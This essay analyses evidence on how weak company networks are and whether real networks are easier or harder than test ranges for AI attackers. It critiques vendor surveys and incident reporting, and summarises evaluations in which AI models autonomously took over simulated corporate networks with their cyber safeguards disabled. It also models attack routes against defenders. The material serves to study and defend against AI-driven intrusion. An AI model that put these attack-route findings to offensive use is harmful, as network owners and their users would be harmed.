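In *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, Shostack (2011) agreed with much of the criticism of security surveys but argued for a small exception. Shostack had earlier co-written that such surveys had "too many flaws to be useful as sources of evidence".

Later work supports an exception for surveys that ask people whether a crime happened to them. In 2012 Ross Anderson, Richard Clayton and six colleagues published the first systematic study of the cost of cybercrime, which measured each kind of crime separately. According to Clayton (2020), tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely online crime cost about ten cents. Spending on defense was about $100 per person. The firms that publish most of the statistics on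 weak networks earn their money from that spending.

The group also guessed in 2012 that about half of all crime had moved online. When Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the work in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), they concluded that several surveys of victims had established this for property crime. The surveys came from several countries, according to the researchers' own summary, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019). One wildly inaccurate answer has little effect on such a survey because it changes the count of victims by only one.

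In the closest study of vendors' reports, *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) read 24 reports from 22 companies that sell protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Even the most detailed reports did not clearly explain how the company identified an attack. Some picked numbers to persuade readers that attacks were growing, and their message was less clear when the data pointed to a decline. A 500 percent increase could represent a small number of attacks, and no report compared the growth with overall internet traffic.

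A comparison of ten data sets from universities and companies, covering 2019 to 2023, found more differences than similarities, even between systems that measured the same type of attack. The data cover floods of traffic, not weak networks. But vendors have the same incentives in both cases, and weak networks are harder for outsiders to measure because they can't be observed from the internet.

### The case for vendors' data

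Vendors hold data that no university could have collected, such as Qualys' billion patch records and first-hand observations of 661 intrusions. Researchers who refused to use commercial data would have very little left. Woods, writing for the insurer Coalition, argues that industry is better placed to publish the latest findings and that academics are better at evaluating them.

Outsiders can use Sophos' raw data to check its categories but not its choice of cases, because Sophos leaves out cases it can't clarify or safely anonymize. Sophos says it also vets the data so that no single customer skews the totals.

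Findings that recur across rival vendors are harder to dismiss, because no single product or company's marketing can explain them. In the study by Hiesgen and colleagues, one type of attack rose in 2020 and fell in 2021 in all five data sets that covered it, although the data sets differed on much else. For company networks, the best example is the badly configured certificate template. SpecterOps sells a tool that finds it, but Maes and the red team at CISA, which sells no products, also found it.

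Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share data or a bias. Verizon's contributors include Sophos, Qualys, Tenable, SpecterOps, Censys, Wiz and CISA, so their figures and Verizon's may partly describe the same cases. Mandiant isn't on the list, which makes its figure of 32 percent for exploited flaws better support for Verizon's 31 percent. Still, both figures depend on victims noticing the intrusion, and vendors with the same kind of customer can all be wrong in the same direction.

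Vendors might also help without publishing their customers' data. Hiesgen and colleagues gave companies a list of attack targets, and the companies reported how many of those targets they had also seen. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes encrypted computation that lets organizations calculate joint figures on their defenses, incidents and losses while each keeps its own data secret. Since organizations without incidents could take part, this could supply the comparison group that breach investigations lack.

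### Samples that organizations don't choose to join

The least biased figures come from samples that organizations can't volunteer for. DSIT's survey is the best of the random samples, but it records what businesses say about their controls without testing them. The Interior Department's inspectors tried to guess the password of every active account, and Dunagan and colleagues mapped a whole organization, but each study covers only one institution. Censys scans nearly every public address but can detect almost nothing on the internal networks behind them.

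Compulsory testing would come closest to the calculation with 90 percent coverage. CISA's unannounced exercises at federal agencies are compulsory, but CISA publishes no takeover rate for them.

Some countries legally require organizations to report incidents, but this doesn't remove selection. Ali and Hicks, whose research Britain's NCSC funded, used freedom of information requests to collect reports made in 2024 under British rules for essential services such as water, health and transport. They found 30 cybersecurity incidents, compared with 89 the NCSC classed as significant or highly significant in its own reporting year. The NCSC's count covers a slightly different period and includes organizations outside the regulated sectors, so missing reports don't account for the whole gap. But the energy regulator had received no reports, and the Scottish Government received 11 of its 20 reports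 more than 72 hours after the incident. Collections of public cases miss far more incidents. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3 percent become public.

The law's definition of an incident also determines what the reports contain, because operators have to report events that seriously interrupt their service. In health care in England, all five cyber incidents that met this threshold were ransomware, which stops hospitals from working. An intruder who quietly copied records might not have met it. The health department held no data on how the intruders got in for any of the five. In Scotland, five of the seven cyber incidents in health care came from a breach at a single supplier. Another involved Kerberoasting, an attack on service account passwords, and led staff to shut down servers.

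## Are real networks easier or harder for AI attackers than ranges?

Figures on passwords, patches and permissions describe a network, but finding out how well an AI could attack it requires a test, and researchers have mostly run such tests on ranges. Until April 2026, no model had finished AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two models had taken over a hardened network in every completed run, so conclusions about April's models may not hold for December's.

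### A weakly defended network in 32 steps

In The Last Ones, the earlier of the two ranges, the attacker starts with access to the company's network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the final objective as taking sensitive data out of a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

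Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The older version had got stuck in its ordinary office part.

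Each model made only ten attempts, so the newer version's lead on The Last Ones could be chance. If the nine successes were spread at random across the two versions' twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more about 18 percent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

A long chain turns small differences in skill into large differences in results. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30 percent of the time would need a success rate of

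$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963,$$

or 96.3 percent per step. Finishing 60 percent of the time takes 98.4 percent. Two points of skill at each step therefore double the completion rate. In reality the steps can't be equally hard, because a model with a constant rate of 96.3 percent would complete about 18 steps on average, not 22. The difficult ones must come late in the chain.

The completion rate also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the tester allows. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview got further with more tokens, up to that limit, and AISI expects that it would have continued to improve with a higher one.

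### A hardened network with no planted route

The builders of The Last Ones included a route to the target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range built without a planned route. Zero Energy is the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers tried to anticipate and block an intruder's moves, and security experts then reviewed the design. AISI did not know whether any path to the target existed, so the range could have turned out like Network A in the earlier example, which had none.

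The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has three separate Active Directory forests (groups of domains with their own administrators) for the corporate office, management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, the computers run security software, and administrators work from a dedicated workstation. The workstation is meant to prevent takeovers like the one in Devore's example, in which a domain administrator logged in to a server that an intruder already controlled. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its architecture.

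The models started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login. Their only instruction was to obtain a credential that gives administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | — | — |

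All three models are from OpenAI. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, and AISI thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so twelve straight successes don't prove that the model never fails.

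AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months building the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

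A router misconfiguration made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no password, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test an attacker outside the network and one already inside it. Until then, Zero Energy provides evidence about movement within a network but little evidence about breaking in.

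Specialists spent five months on a small, new network and still left in a misconfiguration that mattered. Harrow's administrators, by contrast, put their remote-access server on the internet over a weekend.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so an attacker using the public version would also have to get around those. The other caveats concern the network, and they don't all point the same way:

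| Zero Energy | Ordinary company network | Probable effect on an attacker in the company |
|---|---|---|
| nobody responds to alerts | some have a team or an outside firm | harder |
| some Windows protections for stored credentials switched off, because they clashed with the test setup | on in some networks | harder |
| a router error exposed internal systems | an outsider needs a foothold first | harder |
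| no legacy systems | most have some | easier |
| no real users | staff click on links, reuse passwords and log in to the wrong machines | easier |
| patches from before September 2026 | many machines are further behind | similar or easier |
| no cloud login service | most have one | unclear |
| smaller than most corporate networks | more ways in, but more to search | unclear |

Zero Energy's network was at least ten weeks behind on patches when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from November 10 to 13, but a company whose machines were all that current would be doing fairly well. In Qualys' latest data, a fifth of the flaws that attackers are known to use were still open after 91 days.

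Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy can't show whether planted routes make a range easier, because their published results come from different models. The useful comparison is within Zero Energy, where one generation of models failed every attempt and the next succeeded every time.

### What defenders change

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender, a comparison that AISI's ranges lack. Without a defender, the attacker captured every hidden string in a small commercial lab in 77 minutes and about half of those on a 15-machine network. It also took control of two scenarios from the firm CYBER RANGES.

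| Scenario | Without a defender | With the most effective AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | 100% of hidden strings | 0% |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | 100% of hidden strings | 0% |
| CYBER RANGES, military intelligence | all 16 hosts | none |
| CYBER RANGES, enterprise | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer |

In tests with defenders on MHBench, an open-source range platform, the reported attacker success rate was 0 to 55 percent. The 55 percent seems to be a share of the hosts the attacker took without defenders. An attacker that went from 11 hosts to 6 would keep 55 percent of its earlier total, but 6 hosts is 46 percent of the 13-host network.

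The defender both hardened the machines, which removes attack routes, and watched for the attacker, which raises the chance of evicting them. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it can't show whether a company would gain more from fixing its weaknesses or from hiring somebody to read its alerts.

In one test on the enterprise scenario, a smaller defender model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and removed malware that the larger model had left alone. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the machines it was defending. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. On the intelligence scenario, which was already well hardened, the small model did as well as the large one. Detecting an intruder seems to help little unless the defender can also respond effectively, as CISA's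 exercises with human defenders also suggest.

The zeros on MHBench are less impressive than they look because each session ended after 60 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, and an attacker that a defender holds off for an hour may get through later.

The defenders also had an easier job than Harrow's administrators would. Nobody works on a range, so an AI defender can close services and change passwords without asking. If it changed the backup account's password at Harrow without updating every script that uses it, the backups would stop. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defenses would struggle to keep pace.

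### The case that real networks are easier

The NCSC, which expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, is the most prominent holder of this view. In November its head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents and blamed long-tolerated weaknesses. Martin quotes him as saying that the risk was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Penetration testers such as Maes reach the same conclusion from their own work.

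The best argument that real networks are easier is that they offer attackers more routes. A range builder usually plants one or a few, so an agent that misses a planted step fails. On the network in CISA's three-month exercise, 42 machines had the risky setting, so an agent that missed one could have tried another.

Legacy systems also help the attacker. Ordinary networks usually contain some unsupported machines, which an agent can easily recognize. Zero Energy has no legacy systems, and its builders had thought about every account.

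Passwords may matter more than legacy systems or misconfigurations. The models that reached real systems during evaluations in the summer of 2026 mostly used basic means such as exposed credentials rather than original research.

If real networks were this easy to attack, though, one might expect more damage. Epoch AI, a research group, mentions this objection in a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. Skeptics point out that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe.

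The skeptics' objection counts against the most alarming forecasts but is weak evidence about how hard networks are to enter. Criminals could already get into many companies with a stolen password, so the number of attacks may depend more on how many criminals there are and how they get paid. The safeguards developers put on public models may also limit attacks. The skeptics made their point before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

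### The case that real networks are harder

The people who build and run ranges, including AISI, Ghanem and RAND, tend to think real networks are harder for AI attackers. Their main reason is that a company's defenders can stop an intruder. On The Last Ones, a model can try anything as often as it likes. On Zero Energy, the security software could block an action, but nobody followed up.

How much this matters depends on how long an intrusion takes and how quickly defenders notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours. Mandiant's median time from an intruder's arrival to discovery was 14 days. If the chance of discovery were the same every hour, defenders with that median would catch only 3 percent of 15.4-hour intrusions and 8 percent of 42.6-hour ones. Among companies that Sophos already monitored, the median was 2 days. On the same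 assumption, their defenders would catch 20 percent of the shorter intrusions and 46 percent of the longer ones.

These percentages are rough. Many intruders reveal themselves on purpose by encrypting files, so their discovery doesn't reflect the defenders' skill. But an agent that tries everything makes more noise than a careful person. The NCSC describes current attack frameworks as easy to detect, and a company that acted on the alerts would do much better than these figures imply.

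Network size is a less certain obstacle. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy's small size gives attackers fewer ways in but less to navigate. On RangeBench, larger networks lowered the models' completion rates by only about ten percentage points. In the test on the university's 8,000 hosts, the best agent still outperformed nine of the ten professionals.

Misleading leads are part of the same problem. An agent might spend a night on a dead end like the Solaris machines in CISA's federal exercise. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour on Zero Energy, so eight wasted hours at that rate would cost less than $90. A dead end therefore matters little to an AI attacker unless defenders are watching, when each one is another chance to get caught.

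Attacks can also crash old systems. If Harrow's payroll machine crashed, the attacker would lose that route, and the outage would bring an administrator to investigate. Lin and colleagues kept a person watching each agent on the university network partly because of this risk. On a range, the attacker would at most have to restart, and the testers can rebuild the machine. Crashes plausibly make real networks harder for AI attackers, but the argument rests on testers' experience, which doesn't show how often a crash would give an AI attacker away.

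### A model of routes

A small calculation shows how extra routes and active defenders pull in opposite directions. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

A range has one seeded route of ten steps. The agent succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, so it reaches the target

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

or 60 percent of the time.

A real network has five routes of six steps each. The steps are a little harder, at 90 percent, because nobody designed them to work. A single route then succeeds $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$, or 53 percent, of the time. If the routes are independent and the agent can try all of them, at least one works

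$$1 - (1 - 0.531)^5 \approx 0.98,$$

or 98 percent of the time. On these assumptions the real network is much easier.

Now defenders arrive, and each attempted route carries a 20 percent chance of eviction. An attempt can end in success (53 percent), in eviction (20 percent) or in a dead end that nobody notices (27 percent). Only after an unnoticed dead end can the agent try the next route, so its chance of success is

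$$0.531 \times (1 + 0.269 + 0.269^2 + 0.269^3 + 0.269^4) \approx 0.73,$$

or 73 percent. If every failed route ends in eviction, the agent gets a single attempt and succeeds 53 percent of the time. The real network is now slightly harder than the range, although it has five times as many routes.

Real networks and ranges are equally hard for an AI agent when defenders have about a 35 percent chance of evicting it on each route it tries, which means evicting it after three of every four failures. Few of the companies in DSIT's survey seem likely to manage that, since a fifth of medium-sized businesses have no security monitoring.

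**Independence** is the assumption that flatters the five routes most. Real routes share steps, because many of them pass through the same choke points, as in Harrow's directory and in the network that Dunagan and colleagues mapped. If the five routes in the model had two of their six steps in common, the agent would first have to get through those two, and its chance without defenders would be

$$0.9^2 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.9^4)^5\right) \approx 0.81,$$

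or 81 percent.

Routes also succeed or fail for shared reasons. One administrator sets the password policy for every service account, and one security product watches every laptop. Suppose half of all networks are badly run and each route into them works 90 percent of the time, while the other half are well run and each route works 16 percent of the time. The average route still works 53 percent of the time, but the agent gets into nearly all of the badly run networks and only 58 percent of the well-run ones, or 79 percent overall.

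The agent's own limits also make routes less independent, because an agent that cannot handle certificates fails on every route that needs one. Some real networks have no route at all. If one in five were like that, the 98 percent figure would fall to 78 percent, even with independent routes in all the others.

### How the answer changes with the model's skill

The same calculation gives different answers for weak and strong models. The table pairs success rates per step of 85, 95 and 99 percent on the range with 75, 90 and 98 percent on the real network. The third column of figures uses the same proportion of failures ending in eviction as the 73 percent case above, 20 of every 47.

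| Agent | Range, one route | Real network, no defenders | Real network, some failures end in eviction | Real network, every failure ends in eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 20% | 62% | 33% | 18% |
| middling | 60% | 98% | 73% | 53% |
| strong | 90% | over 99% | 95% | 89% |

For the weak agent, an undefended real network is three times as easy as the range, because an attacker that usually fails benefits greatly from having five chances. For the strong agent, the values in all the columns are close together, because it rarely needs a second route and rarely fails in a way that defenders could notice.

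The table treats each network as having a fixed number of routes. That was reasonable when attackers relied on published techniques, because they couldn't get into a network that had none of the weaknesses those techniques exploit. A model that can find new flaws has more routes available, so planted flaws matter less as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol found no route through Zero Energy, while both Astra models found at least one.

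Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures this ability more directly. Its FrontierCyber test requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent. They solved 17 and 39 percent of the hard challenges, respectively, and neither solved any in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only approximate. The gap between the models is still large, and it is consistent with their results on Zero Energy.

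OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". A model can reach Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI says its own results support that rating.

Horne's statement that AI has not invented new ways to attack therefore accurately described the attacks his agency was seeing in November, but four weeks later it no longer described what the best models could do. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which calls the progress of frontier models a change in "the risk calculus for all organisations". Criminals who use cheap open models will presumably still need old weaknesses for a while, so a company like Harrow faces both these criminals and attackers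 who use frontier models.

Weaknesses still matter against a model that could take over Harrow without them, because they save it time and money. If it found the backup program's guessable password, the attack would finish sooner, cost less and give the defenders fewer hours to notice. At $168 a network, an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts on targets like Zero Energy. If badly kept networks cost a tenth as much to attack, the same money would buy about 600 attempts, which would change which organizations are worth attacking.

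These comparisons can also quickly become outdated as AI models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI says its measurements don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. It also regards the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the result.

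### An experiment that changes only the number of weaknesses

To measure the effect of weakness density, researchers would build several versions of one network, with the same hosts, accounts, layout, starting point, token budget and monitoring. Only the number of working routes would change, say from 0 to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. A program would draw each version's routes at random from a large pool, so that the versions with many routes did not also happen to have the easiest ones.

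A second series would keep the routes the same and add weaknesses that lead nowhere, as in Networks B and C, to test whether this clutter protects a network by wasting the attacker's time. Running both series with and without defenders would show how much the results depend on them.

The experiment needs about 80 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 60 percent success rate from an 80 percent one. Running all six versions would take 480 runs and cost about $80,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, not counting any defenders. With 12 runs per version, only very large differences would show up reliably.

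Two design problems come from Zero Energy. Builders can't guarantee that a version has no routes, because a strong model may find one they did not know about. They would have to read the logs to see which route each run took. A strong model might also succeed on every version, and success rates would then not show which versions were harder. Researchers would need to compare time, cost and the number of alerts instead.

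Existing experiments change more than one thing at a time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied the defenders, who also removed weaknesses. AISI changed the controls, routes and models between The Last Ones and Zero Energy. RangeBench comes closest because it keeps the same planted weaknesses while their density falls, but its network also grows and the number of planned routes stays at one. None of these is the full experiment, and it isn't clear that anyone has run it.

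AISI could provide a small part of this evidence by correcting the router error in the next version of Zero Energy, changing nothing else, and running the same two Astra models again. The difference in time and cost would show how much one real, accidental misconfiguration helped an attacker.
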